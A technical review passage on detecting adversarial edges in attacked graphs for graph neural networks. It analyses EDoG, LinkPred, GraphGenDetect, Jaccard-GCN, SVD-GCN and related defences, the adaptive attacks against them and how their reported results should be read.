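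LinkPred extends a later version of this idea. In *When Recommendation Goes Wrong*, Perozzi, Schueppert and colleagues (2016) built a system to remove erroneous recommendations from Google's Related Places. The system checks whether each suggested link fits the structure of the graph and whether the two places are related in meaning. However, nobody had designed those errors to pass the check.

*Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) describes the same approach in network security, where it is used against intruders who move from one machine to another. Defenders of computer networks have some extra evidence, because two machines may connect many times and defenders can count the connections, while a citation appears only once.

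An existing edge, unlike a predicted one, can count as evidence for itself when it is scored. The matrix formula for the Katz index includes paths that go back and forth over the same edge. Suppose a false edge joins two nodes that have ten neighbours each and no other short route between them. There are still 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 paths of length three between them, all of which use the false edge. With $\beta = 0.05$, these paths add 0.0024 to the score, almost as much as a shared neighbour would. A detector can avoid this by removing each edge before scoring it.

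### LinkPred

LinkPred describes a pair of nodes by five simple features and a sixth number calculated by a GCN. If $h_u$ and $h_v$ are the lists of numbers that the GCN produces for the two nodes, the sixth feature is

$$b_{uv} = h_u^{\top} B\, h_v$$

where $B$ is a matrix that the model learns. This is called a bilinear feature. It is more flexible than a plain similarity score, because two nodes don't have to be alike to get a high value. Suppose the GCN represents statistics papers as (1, 0) and biology papers as (0, 1). Their ordinary dot product is zero, but $b_{uv}$ equals the entry of $B$ in the first row and second column. If biology papers often cite statistics papers, training can make that entry large.

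Logistic regression then turns the six numbers into a probability:

$$p_{uv} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}x_{uv} + c)}}$$

Here $x_{uv}$ contains the six features, $w$ contains their weights, and $c$ is a constant. In training, pairs with an edge are positive examples and pairs without one are negative examples. The suspicion score can be $1 - p_{uv}$.

The GCN feature is useful when the structure of the graph gives little evidence about a link. If a paper has only one link, it cannot share a neighbour with the paper at the other end, so common neighbours and Adamic–Adar are both zero whether the link is genuine or false. The words in the two papers may still show whether they are related.

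However, a GCN that runs on the attacked graph has already averaged over the false edge. Suppose two nodes have values +1 and −1, and each has one neighbour with the same value as itself. Averaging each node with its neighbour leaves these values unchanged, so their product is −1. If an attacker joins the two nodes, the averages become (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 and −1/3, and the product is −1/9, so the false edge makes its two ends look much more alike.

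### GraphGenDetect

GraphGenDetect learns to build a graph one edge at a time. Such a model needs many example graphs, but the defender has only one, so Xu and colleagues divide it into overlapping subgraphs, one for each node. Each subgraph contains everything within two steps of its node, which is also the reach of a two-layer GCN. This gives 2,708 subgraphs for Cora.

The procedure for each subgraph is:

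1. Keep the nodes and remove all the edges.
2. Put the edges back one at a time, in random order.
3. At every step, use the partly built subgraph to give each pair of nodes a score for how likely they are to be connected.
4. Average each pair's scores over the steps.

Training should raise the scores of connected pairs and lower the scores of the others. If $p_t(u,v)$ is the score of a pair after $t$ edges, expressed as a probability, a cross-entropy loss for this purpose can take the form

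$$L = -\sum_{t=0}^{m-1} \left[ \sum_{(u,v) \in E_S} \ln p_t(u,v) + \sum_{(u,v) \notin E_S} \ln\left(1-p_t(u,v)\right) \right]$$

where $E_S$ is the set of edges in the complete subgraph and $m$ is their number.

For example, suppose nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a four-node subgraph are all connected to each other, and an attacker has connected the fourth node, $d$, to $c$. The edges return in the order $bc$, $cd$, $ab$, $ac$. The scores for the pair $ac$ before each addition might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.6. The last score is higher because $a$ and $c$ now share the neighbour $b$. The pair $cd$ never gains a shared neighbour, and its scores might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 0.25. Subtracting each average from 1 gives suspicion scores of 0.4 for the genuine edge $ac$ and 0.75 for the false edge $cd$.

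The random order partly solves the problem that an edge can support itself. Until an edge returns, its score depends only on the node features and the other edges. Averaging over orders also matters because a single order can be misleading. If $ac$ had come first, the model would have scored it before any structural evidence supported it.

### Why most of the training subgraphs are clean

The defender has to train GraphGenDetect on the attacked graph, so using the whole graph as one training example would include the adversarial edges. Xu and colleagues argue that when the graph is cut into small pieces, most contain no adversarial edges.

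On Cora, a single adversarial edge typically appears in less than 1% of the 2,708 subgraphs. Suppose the edge joins two papers that have four links each, including the new one, and no neighbours in common. The two papers and their six other neighbours are all within two steps of both ends, so the edge appears in their 8 subgraphs, or 0.3% of the total. It appears in a few more if other nodes are exactly two steps from both ends. The share is higher for well-connected papers. An edge to a paper with 100 links appears in at least 100 subgraphs, or nearly 4%.

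For several edges, Xu and colleagues use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one event is no more than the sum of the individual chances. If one edge appears in a fraction $q$ of the subgraphs, then

$$\Pr(\text{a random subgraph contains at least one of } k \text{ adversarial edges}) \le kq$$

Five edges like the one above would therefore affect at most 1.5% of the subgraphs, and fewer if all five touch the same target. For a target with four genuine neighbours and five false ones, where each false neighbour has three other links, about 25 subgraphs (0.9%) contain an adversarial edge. But these include the subgraphs around the target, which the detector needs in order to score the false edges.

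The bound is less reassuring for attacks on the whole graph. At an attack rate of 5%, Cora has 271 adversarial edges, and $kq$ is 80%. If the edges were spread independently, about 55% of the subgraphs would contain at least one. Cutting the graph into subgraphs also barely changes the overall share of adversarial edges in the training data. They make up 4.8% of the edges in the attacked graph, and their share across the subgraphs will be similar unless the nodes they connect have unusually many or few neighbours.

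*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025), a later defense, divides the graph into subgraphs in a way that does provide a guarantee. It assigns each edge to exactly one subgraph using a hash function, a fixed rule that converts the names of the edge's two ends into a number. A classifier predicts a node's class from each subgraph separately, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting an edge can therefore change at most one vote. If one class leads another by 40 votes to 20, for example, nine such changes cannot reverse the result. Li and Wang report that with 200 changes allowed, about 70% of test nodes had a correct prediction that provably could not change.

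EDoG's subgraphs overlap, so one edge can affect many of them, and the sampling argument does not limit how much any edge's score can change. Li and Wang's method protects the prediction but does not identify the false edges.

### Discarding half the edges before training

Because a strong attack can contaminate many subgraphs, EDoG discards the most suspicious half of the edges before training GraphGenDetect. This filter is only meant to give the model cleaner examples, so the discarded edges still need a final score.

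The filter removes half the edges even though the attacker has added only 5%, but it doesn't have to be very accurate to help. If the suspicious half of the attacked Cora graph contains 90% of the 271 adversarial edges, the other half has 2,850 edges, of which about 27 are adversarial. Their share falls from 4.8% to about 1%, but the filter also removes about 2,600 genuine edges, or 48% of them. If the first ranking were no better than guessing, the defender would lose a similar number of genuine edges without reducing the adversarial share.

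Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had already tried a similar two-stage method for ordinary link prediction. They scored every existing edge, deleted the lowest-scoring ones, and recalculated all the scores on the remaining graph. The Katz index did consistently well with this step, although their networks had not been attacked.

More recent work supports the reason for filtering. In *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement*, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that a link predictor trained on attacked graphs suffered because the adversarial edges served as positive examples. They then kept only edges whose ends had similar features and similar positions in the graph. When they kept 40% of the edges, about 95% of those were clean. But a classifier that used this reduced graph was far less accurate than one with clean data, because the filter had also removed so many genuine edges.

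The filter also removed a larger share of edges from nodes with few neighbours, so the link predictor learned mainly from well-connected nodes. In and colleagues responded by adding edges to the filtered graph and training separately on groups of nodes with different degrees. EDoG's filter could have the same problem, which would matter because an attacker can often use a single edge to get a low-degree node misclassified.

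A filter can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it removes a genuine citation between two papers that have little in common. If training then uses the two papers as a negative example, meaning an unconnected pair, GraphGenDetect learns that such papers should not be connected. It will then give the citation a low score, which will seem to confirm that removing it was correct. A defender could avoid this by leaving removed pairs out of the negative examples.

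### Several adversarial edges on one node

Discarding edges helps with training, but when an attacker adds many edges to the same target, the false edges can make each other look normal.

Suppose the target has three genuine neighbours, and the attacker wants to connect it to three papers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which all cite each other. If the attacker adds only the edge to $x_1$, the target and $x_1$ share no neighbours. If the attacker adds all three edges, they share $x_2$ and $x_3$. If each of those has four links, the Adamic–Adar score of the false edge to $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2/ln 4 = 1.44. If the target's genuine neighbours are not connected to each other, the genuine edges still score 0, and a detector based on shared neighbours would rank all three as more suspicious than the false ones.

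The GCN feature can fail in the same way. If the target and its genuine neighbours have the value +1 and the new neighbours have −1, one false edge lowers the target's average from 1 to 0.6. Three false edges lower it to 1/7, almost halfway between the two groups, so a link to the second group no longer looks improbable.

Xu and colleagues therefore look at the mix of classes around each node. Their features include the number of different classes among the node's neighbours, the average number of neighbours per class, the sizes of the largest and second-largest classes, and the standard deviation of the class sizes. Suppose the target's three genuine neighbours are in class 1 and the attacker has added three in class 2. The table gives these features for the target before and after the attack, and for an ordinary node with five neighbours in one class and one in another. The averages and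 standard deviations cover only classes that have at least one neighbour.

| Feature of the node's neighbours | Target before the attack | Target after the attack | Ordinary node with six neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average number per class | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of the largest class | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Size of the second-largest class | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of class sizes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

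The attacked node differs from the ordinary one because the two largest classes in its neighbourhood are equal in size. In a homophilous graph, one class usually dominates a node's neighbourhood. Neither the number of classes nor the average separates the two nodes.

The detector represents an edge by joining the features of its two end nodes into one list. Xu and colleagues name six features per node, which would give 12 numbers per edge, but they say the list has 10, which would fit five features per node. Anyone reimplementing the detector has to decide how to resolve this mismatch.

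A one-class support vector machine, or SVM, then looks for unusual edges. An ordinary SVM learns to separate two labelled groups, while the one-class version gets a single unlabelled collection and draws a boundary around most of it. In its standard form it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\top}\phi(z_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

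where $z_i$ is the list of features for edge $i$, $n$ is the number of edges, and $\phi$ transforms the features so that the boundary can be curved. The variable $\xi_i$ measures how far an edge falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of training edges that may do so. The value $\rho - w^{\top}\phi(z)$ is higher for more unusual edges, so it can serve as a suspicion score. The SVM needs no examples of attacks, but it does assume that most of the graph is normal.

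The detector also needs the classes of the neighbours, but most nodes in Cora have no label, so it has to use predicted classes for those. This may work well for an attack on one target, because the attacker is trying to change only the target's prediction. An attack on the whole graph can make many of the predicted classes wrong.

Even with the right classes for the neighbours, the outlier score is better at finding the target than at finding the false edges. All six of the target's edges include the same features for the target, so they can differ only in the features of the other end. If the attack has succeeded and the detector uses the target's new predicted class, a genuine edge can look more unusual than a false one. This is because a false neighbour in class 2 appears to have another class 2 neighbour, as expected, while a genuine neighbour in class 1 appears to have a neighbour in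 class 2. EDoG therefore also needs the scores that estimate whether each pair of nodes belongs together.

### When EDoG uses the outlier score

EDoG includes the outlier score for an edge only if

$$d_u + d_v > 6$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of its two ends. For nodes with few neighbours, the class mix is not very informative. A genuine paper with two neighbours in different classes has a perfectly even split, just like the target in the table, but there is nothing unusual about it.

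In that example, the target has six neighbours after the attack. Each false neighbour has at least one link, so its degree and the target's add up to at least seven, and EDoG includes the outlier score. If the attacker instead adds a single edge from the same target to a paper that had one link before, the target has degree 4 and the other paper has degree 2. Their sum is 6, so EDoG leaves out the outlier score.

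This rule does not restrict the outlier score to a few exceptional nodes. Cora papers have four links on average, and well-connected papers appear in more edges, so the degrees of an edge's two endpoints must add up to at least 8 on average. But a few papers with many links raise that average, so many edges may still fall below the threshold.

Xu and colleagues designed the combination to exploit a trade-off the attacker faces. An attacker who adds only a few edges can keep the target's neighbourhood looking normal, but nearly all the training subgraphs stay clean, so GraphGenDetect has a good chance of recognising the false edges. Adding more edges contaminates the training data and lets the false edges support each other, but it also changes the class mix around the target, which the outlier detector can detect.

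The trade-off is convincing when all the adversarial edges touch one target, but less so for an attack on the whole graph, such as Metattack. If each node gains at most one false neighbour, few neighbourhoods will look unusual, yet more than half of the training subgraphs could contain an adversarial edge. EDoG then depends mostly on the filter and on genuine edges still greatly outnumbering false ones. An indirect attack can also avoid an obvious change around the target, although the nodes at the ends of the new edges may still look unusual.

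### Adversarial deletions

Like any method that scores existing edges, EDoG cannot find deleted ones. Xu and colleagues suggest applying it to the inverse graph, which connects two nodes exactly when the original does not. An edge deleted from the original appears as an added edge in the inverse graph.

This works as a definition, but it undermines the methods EDoG relies on. The inverse of Cora has about 3.66 million edges, and each node is connected to about 2,700 of the 2,707 others. Almost every pair has thousands of common neighbours, so that measure is nearly useless. The sampling argument also fails, because practically every node is within two steps of every other. Each two-hop subgraph would be the whole inverse graph, and a single deletion would appear in all 2,708 of them.

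A defender could instead use LinkPred on the original graph and look for unconnected pairs with a high probability of an edge. This is ordinary link prediction, with the imbalance that Rattigan and Jensen described. If an attacker deleted five edges from Cora, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would on average rank about 366,000 unconnected pairs that the attacker had not touched above a given deleted edge. Many of those pairs would be papers on the same subject that do not cite each other.

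## What EDoG's experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested EDoG on three real graphs and two kinds of synthetic graph. The real graphs are Cora, Citeseer and a large company's private graph of transaction rules. The synthetic ones are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected, and scale-free graphs, in which most nodes have few edges and a few have very many.

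The experiments tested EDoG against four attacks without giving it advance information about any of them. Three target a particular node: an attack that adds a single edge, a direct attack on the target's own edges, and an indirect attack through other nodes. The fourth, Metattack, has no single target. The experiments were small, with 6, 10 or 20 targets per graph, depending on the attack.

### Average results

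The table compares EDoG with the Katz index, which needs no training. It gives each method's mean AUC over the three real graphs when the defender does not know the attack type. The last two columns convert each AUC into the number of clean edges, out of every 1,000, that rank above an average adversarial edge.

| Attack | EDoG: AUC | Katz: AUC | EDoG: clean edges ranked above, per 1,000 | Katz: clean edges ranked above, per 1,000 |
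|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-edge | 0.861 | 0.850 | 139 | 150 |
| Direct | 0.755 | 0.621 | 245 | 379 |
| Indirect | 0.829 | 0.799 | 171 | 201 |
| Metattack | 0.728 | 0.696 | 272 | 304 |

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.8 against four attacks. But the averages in the table exceed 0.8 for only two of the attacks, and the mean over all four is 0.79.

EDoG has a higher average than Katz against every attack, but most of its advantage comes from the direct attack. This fits the reasoning behind the outlier detector. Several false edges on one target can raise each other's Katz scores, but they can also make the mix of classes around the target more unusual.

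EDoG and the Katz index differ by only 0.011 on single-edge attacks, which is weak evidence that either is better with so few targets. If each target counts equally and there are 20 per graph, the most in these tests, moving one target's false edge from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the mean over three graphs by 1/60, or 0.017. With 10 targets per graph, the mean would fall by 0.033. Some of this variation would cancel out if both detectors scored the same attacked graphs. Even so, a defender who expects single-edge attacks has little reason to train EDoG instead of computing the Katz index.

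The averages also don't show that Katz had the higher AUC in four of the 12 combinations of three graphs and four attacks.

### Results on each graph

The private graph raises EDoG's averages considerably for the two attacks that were hardest to detect:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Private graph | Mean of Cora and Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0.933 | 0.666 |
| Metattack | 0.688 | 0.522 | 0.972 | 0.605 |

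Without the private graph, EDoG's mean AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.666 against direct attacks and from 0.728 to 0.605 against Metattack. On Citeseer, EDoG detected Metattack's edges barely better than chance.

The weak results against Metattack on the citation graphs are not surprising, since Metattack's edges can reach many training subgraphs without making many neighbourhoods look unusual. The same should be true of the private graph, yet the AUC there was 0.972, so something about that graph must make false edges much easier to recognise. Its genuine edges may follow a more regular pattern than citations do, but outside researchers cannot check this without the data.

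The private graph is still worth considering, because a company's transaction data is closer to a real use of the detector than a citation network is, and EDoG may work well on other graphs of that kind. But three graphs are too few for their mean to predict how well EDoG will do on a fourth. A defender would learn more by adding some false edges to their own graph and measuring how highly EDoG ranks them, although that test would cover only the kinds of edge the defender thought to add.

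### What knowing the attack type adds

Xu and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.85 when the defender knows the attack type, about 0.06 above the mean across four attacks when the defender does not. On a graph with as many edges as Cora, this gain would mean that about 300 fewer clean edges rank as more suspicious than an average adversarial edge.

Knowing the attack helps because the defender can choose the component that suits that attack, such as link prediction when the target has few neighbours, instead of relying on EDoG's general rule about degrees.

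The reported gain probably overstates what a defender could achieve. Xu and colleagues specify which component to use for each type of attack, but most of the figures they report for this rule match the best-performing component, even where they specify a different one. Even a defender who knows the attack type can't know in advance which component will score highest on a particular set of targets.

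Choosing the best component after seeing the results raises the average AUC even when no component is better than the others. Suppose three components each have a true AUC of 0.80, and the small number of targets gives each measurement an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the three measurements will average about 0.84. That gain of 0.04 is due entirely to chance, and it is about two-thirds of the 0.06 that knowledge of the attack seems to add.

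The same issue affects comparisons with other detectors. In one of the paper's later tables, the figures labeled "EDoG" match those obtained by choosing the component with knowledge of the attack. A fair comparison with a detector that lacks this knowledge would use the lower figures in the first table above.

### How much work an inspector would have

One of EDoG's better results on Cora is an AUC of 0.914. Cora has 5,429 clean edges, so at that AUC about 470 of them would rank above an adversarial edge on average. An inspector who starts with the most suspicious citation and takes a minute to check each one would need nearly eight hours to reach the adversarial edge. That is feasible for an important case, but not as a daily check. For direct attacks on Cora, where the AUC is 0.677, about 1,750 clean edges would rank above an adversarial edge on average, and checking them would take 29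 hours.

These AUCs are averages, and the same average can describe very different results. Suppose a defender tests ten single-edge attacks on Cora. The mean AUC is 0.914 if every false edge has about 470 clean edges ranked above it. It is also 0.914 if nine false edges rank first and the tenth has about 4,670 clean edges above it. An inspector who checks only the top edge of each graph would catch none of the attacks in the first case and nine in the second. For inspectors who can check only a few edges, it would be more useful to know how often EDoG ranks a false edge among the first 10, 50 or 100.

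In a direct attack, all the added edges share the target, so an inspector who finds one of them through the ranking knows where to look for the others. Suppose an attacker adds five edges, which have 100, 900, 1,700, 2,500 and 3,570 clean edges ranked above them, respectively. The average is 1,754, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.677. But the inspector reaches the first false edge after checking 100 clean ones, and can then examine the target's other edges without following the ranking.

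Removing edges automatically is riskier than having someone inspect them, because a detector can have an excellent AUC without separating a target's false edges from its genuine ones. For example, a target on Cora might have four genuine edges and five false ones. If a detector gives all nine the same score, higher than any other edge's, its AUC is above 0.999, because each false edge ties with only four clean edges and ranks above the other 5,425. An inspector would have just nine edges to check, but a program that removed every edge with that score would cut the target off from all its genuine neighbours.

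EDoG's outlier detector is better at finding the target than at telling the target's adversarial edges from its legitimate ones. An AUC over the whole graph partly measures how well the detector finds the right neighbourhood. To judge whether EDoG can clean a graph automatically, a defender would also need the AUC among the target's edges.

### Random edges and synthetic graphs

Xu and colleagues also ran a test with random edges, and the results were uneven. Random edges are a useful comparison because they aren't chosen to mislead the classifier but are often improbable. If a detector ranks random edges as highly as adversarial ones, it is probably detecting edges that don't fit the graph, whether or not they mislead the classifier.

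Whether that is a fault depends on the defender's goal. Someone looking for forged citations would also want to find random ones, but someone trying to restore a particular prediction may spend most of their time on data errors that don't affect it.

Erdős–Rényi graphs take this comparison to its limit. If $p$ is the chance that any two nodes are connected, then

$$\Pr(A_{uv}=1 \mid \text{all other edges}) = p$$

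for every pair. Shared neighbours and short paths therefore give no information about whether an edge belongs in the graph. Even a perfect link predictor that used only the graph's structure would give every pair the same probability, and its AUC for randomly added edges would be 0.5. A detector can do better against an attack on such a graph only if the attacker's choices follow a pattern, or if the nodes have features that provide other evidence.

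In a scale-free graph, the degrees themselves are informative. When edges form at random but each node's expected degree is fixed, the chance of an edge between two nodes is roughly

$$p_{uv} \approx \frac{d_u d_v}{2m}$$

where $m$ is the number of edges in the graph. With 5,000 edges, two nodes of degree 2 have a 0.04% chance of being connected, while two nodes of degree 50 have a 25% chance. A link predictor that learns this will be suspicious of edges between nodes with few neighbours. Attackers often prefer such nodes, but many genuine edges also connect them. Good results on scale-free graphs could therefore depend on how strongly an attack favours low-degree nodes, and might not carry over to one that uses well-connected nodes.

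### The attack designed to avoid EDoG

All the results so far come from attackers who ignore the detector. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that nearly all defenses for graph neural networks had been evaluated only against such attackers, which made the defenses look more robust than they were. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of EDoG.

Xu and colleagues tested EDoG against an attacker who knows the whole detection process. This attacker first runs EDoG on the clean graph to see which possible edges look suspicious, then adds only edges from the least suspicious 25%, choosing the most harmful ones available. In most cases, this restriction reduced the attack's success by more than half. Xu and colleagues conclude that even this attacker would have difficulty bypassing EDoG.

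The experiment is evidence that attacks become less effective when they have to avoid detection by EDoG. If the most harmful edges had also been the least suspicious, the restriction would have made little difference. But many attacks can still succeed after the success rate falls by more than half. For example, an attack whose success rate drops from 90% to 40% still misleads the classifier on two targets out of five. An attacker who needs to succeed on only one target, no matter which, can test the attack on a private copy of the graph and use it only where it works.

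Some of the fall may also occur because the attacker has fewer edges to choose from, whatever their scores. Suppose exactly two possible edges could each change a target's prediction. If the attacker could use only a random quarter of all possible edges, the chance that neither was available would be 56%. With ten such edges, the chance that none was available would be 6%. Running the attack with a random quarter would show how much of the fall comes from EDoG's scores and how much from the smaller choice.

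#### Whether the permitted edges escape detection

The drop in success measures how much damage the attacker gives up. A defender also needs to know whether EDoG detects the edges that the attacker still adds, but the test does not measure the AUC on those edges.

The answer depends partly on what the 25% refers to. If it means a quarter of all unconnected pairs, an attacker on Cora can still choose from about 915,000 edges, almost 170 times the number of genuine edges. Many of these pairs could look less likely than a real citation, and EDoG might still rank them near the top of its list.

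A limit based instead on the scores of existing edges is much stricter, because every permitted edge must look less suspicious than at least 75% of the clean ones. If the scores stay the same after the attack, EDoG's AUC on the added edges cannot exceed 0.25, which is worse than guessing. Any attack that succeeded under this limit would therefore also have escaped detection.

But the scores change as edges are added. The attacker calculates them once, on the clean graph, while the defender trains EDoG on the attacked graph. Several edges added to the same target can make each other look more suspicious or more genuine. An attacker could exploit this by recalculating the scores after each addition.

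#### Other thresholds

A limit of 25% may be stricter than a real attacker needs. If an inspector has time to check only the top 10% of Cora's edges, the attacker only has to keep the false edges out of that 10%, not make them look more ordinary than most genuine citations.

The attacker's success and risk of detection should therefore both rise as the limit becomes looser. Repeating the attack with several limits, say 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, would be more informative than testing only one, if EDoG were run again on each attacked graph and both the attack's success and EDoG's detection results were reported. A defender could then see how many attacks would get past an inspector with a given amount of time.

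#### Optimising against the classifier and the detector together

A fixed limit also separates two decisions that an attacker would prefer to make together. A slightly more suspicious edge may be worth using if it does much more harm. One way to express this trade-off for a target node $t$ is

$$\max_{A'} \; L\left(f_\theta(A',X)_t,\,y_t\right) - \lambda \sum_{(u,v)\,\in\, E'\setminus E} s_{A'}(u,v)$$

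subject to the usual budget. The sum covers the edges that the attacker has added, and $s_{A'}(u,v)$ is the suspicion score that EDoG gives an edge after training on the attacked graph. The number $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. At zero, this is an ordinary attack, and a higher value makes the attacker accept less damage in exchange for less suspicious edges.

For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and the attacker can add one edge. Edge $a$ would raise the loss to 3.0 and have a suspicion score of 0.9, while edge $b$ would raise it to 2.5 and have a score of 0.3. The objective is 1.2 for $a$ and 1.9 for $b$, so the attacker chooses $b$. A third edge that raised the loss to only 1.0, with a score of 0.1, would be the least suspicious of the three, but the attacker would still prefer $b$ because the third edge's objective would be only 0.8.

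This problem is hard to solve with gradients. EDoG trains several models, discards half the edges and applies a degree threshold, and the results of some of these steps change abruptly when an edge changes. However, the attacker doesn't have to use gradients. *EvA* (2025) presents an attack based on a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of possible solutions, combines the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. It works directly with whole edges, so it avoids the fractional edge changes that PGD later has to convert to whole ones. In the paper's experiments, the attack did much better than PRBCD, a leading gradient-based attack.

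The attacker in *EvA* only needs to calculate the objective for each candidate graph, without knowing how the objective's parts work. The attacker can therefore choose goals other than lowering accuracy. One version of the attack targets conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible classes with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Another makes robustness certificates less effective. An attacker with a copy of EDoG could optimize the combined objective above in the same way.

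The main obstacle would be computing time. If the attacker kept 100 candidate graphs in each of 100 rounds and retrained EDoG on every one, the attack would require 10,000 training runs. A faster version could train EDoG once, reuse its weights to score many candidates, and retrain it only for the most promising ones. The scores would be less accurate during the search, but the attacker could check the final edges against a newly trained detector before using them.

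## Similarity and low-rank filters, and the adaptive attacks that defeated them

Two other early defenses are much simpler than EDoG, which has to train several models before it can score an edge. Jaccard-GCN removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns. Researchers call this approach purification because it cleans the graph before the classifier uses it.

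Both filters did well against attacks designed without considering them. When attackers accounted for the filters, Jaccard-GCN offered little or no protection, and SVD-GCN did far worse than an undefended GCN.

### Jaccard-GCN

Wu and colleagues based their filter on an experiment. They attacked one node in Cora-ML with Nettack, and a GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the GCN learn a weight for every edge while training on the attacked graph, it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most edges between the target and nodes that had few features in common with it received low weights, so they skipped the learning step and removed such edges directly.

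For each edge, the filter calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes (the number of features they share divided by the number that either has). It removes every edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold, which was zero in the original experiments. Suppose there are six possible words and the target paper has the features 110100. The table shows whether the filter keeps or removes its edges to three other papers.

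| Neighbor | Features | Shared by both | Only in one | Similarity | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 100110 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Kept |
| $b$ | 001111 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 | Kept |
| $c$ | 001011 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Removed |

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 targets per graph with Nettack and three gradient-based attacks. Without the filter, a retrained GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly after any attack. With it, the GCN classified between 60% and 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML and between 77.5% and 82.5% on Citeseer. On clean graphs, the filter barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer.

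Wu and colleagues took the similar results across attacks as a sign that the defense does not depend on the attack. But all four attacks chose edges without accounting for the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can connect the target to paper $b$ instead of paper $c$, since one shared word is enough for an edge to pass.

### SVD-GCN

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, designed their defense specifically around Nettack. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

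$$A = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of one pattern, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe which nodes are involved in it. Keeping only the first $r$ terms gives $A_r$, the closest rank-$r$ approximation to $A$. SVD-GCN trains and runs a GCN on $A_r$ instead of $A$, and treats the feature matrix the same way.

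Suppose a graph consists of two groups of ten papers. Every paper has an edge to every other paper in its group and, to keep the arithmetic simple, to itself. A rank-2 approximation reproduces this graph exactly, using one pattern for each group. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups, the new rank-2 approximation gives that edge a value of 0.19, while the genuine edges all stay close to 1. It also gives a value of 0.09 to some pairs that have no edge, such as a paper at one end of the false edge paired with any of the other nine papers in the opposite group. SVD-GCN therefore weakens false edges rather than deleting them, and spreads some of the remaining weight over other pairs.

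Entezari and colleagues expected this to work against Nettack because its changes involve few nodes and so should form a weak pattern. If a direct attack changes $n$ edges that all touch the target, the largest singular value of the change is $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree $d_t$ plus two, so the attack is weaker than every pattern in the approximation if

$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d_t + 2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d_t < \sigma_r^2 - 2$$

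If $\sigma_r$ is 5, for example, this holds for targets with fewer than 23 edges. Entezari and colleagues chose $r = 10$ and estimated that fewer than 0.4% of the nodes in each of their three graphs had a degree of at least $\sigma_{10}^2$.

The table gives the share of 40 targets that the GCN classified correctly, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, after Nettack | SVD-GCN, clean | SVD-GCN, after Nettack |
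|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 83% | 2% | 80% | 64% |
| Cora-ML | 82% | 1% | 76% | 59% |

The improvement under attack is large, although the filter costs 3 to 6 percentage points on clean graphs.

However, the inequality compares only the strength of the patterns, not their direction. A rank-$r$ approximation keeps any part of a change that lines up with the patterns it already contains, however weak that part is. An attacker can therefore look for edges that line up with those patterns.

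Entezari and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their attack, LowBlow, takes the matrix of Nettack's changes and replaces some of its strongest patterns with those of the clean graph. LowBlow reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 31% on Citeseer and 35% on Cora-ML. They did not consider this a serious weakness, because the attacked graph failed Nettack's test for changes in the degree distribution. When they kept only edge changes that passed the test, the attack again affected mainly weak patterns, which SVD-GCN removes.

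Mujkanovic and colleagues note that LowBlow does not produce an ordinary graph, because it gives fractional values to many node pairs. Its results therefore do not show how well SVD-GCN would withstand an attacker who adds and deletes whole edges.

### GNNGuard and ProGNN

GNNGuard also relies on similarity, but it repeats the comparison before every layer of the network. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. GNNGuard ignores edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives the remaining edges more weight the more alike their ends are. After the first layer, it compares the network's internal representations instead of the original features. A false edge that passes the first comparison can then make its own two ends look more alike, as with the GCN feature in LinkPred.

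ProGNN combines several properties of clean graphs. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced it, starts from the observation that many real graphs are sparse and low-rank. ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the classifier by minimizing

$$L_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(S,X)\right) + \beta_1 \lVert S-A \rVert_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{u,v} S_{uv}\left\lVert \frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_u}} - \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_v}} \right\rVert^2 + \beta_3 \lVert S \rVert_* + \beta_4 \lVert S \rVert_1$$

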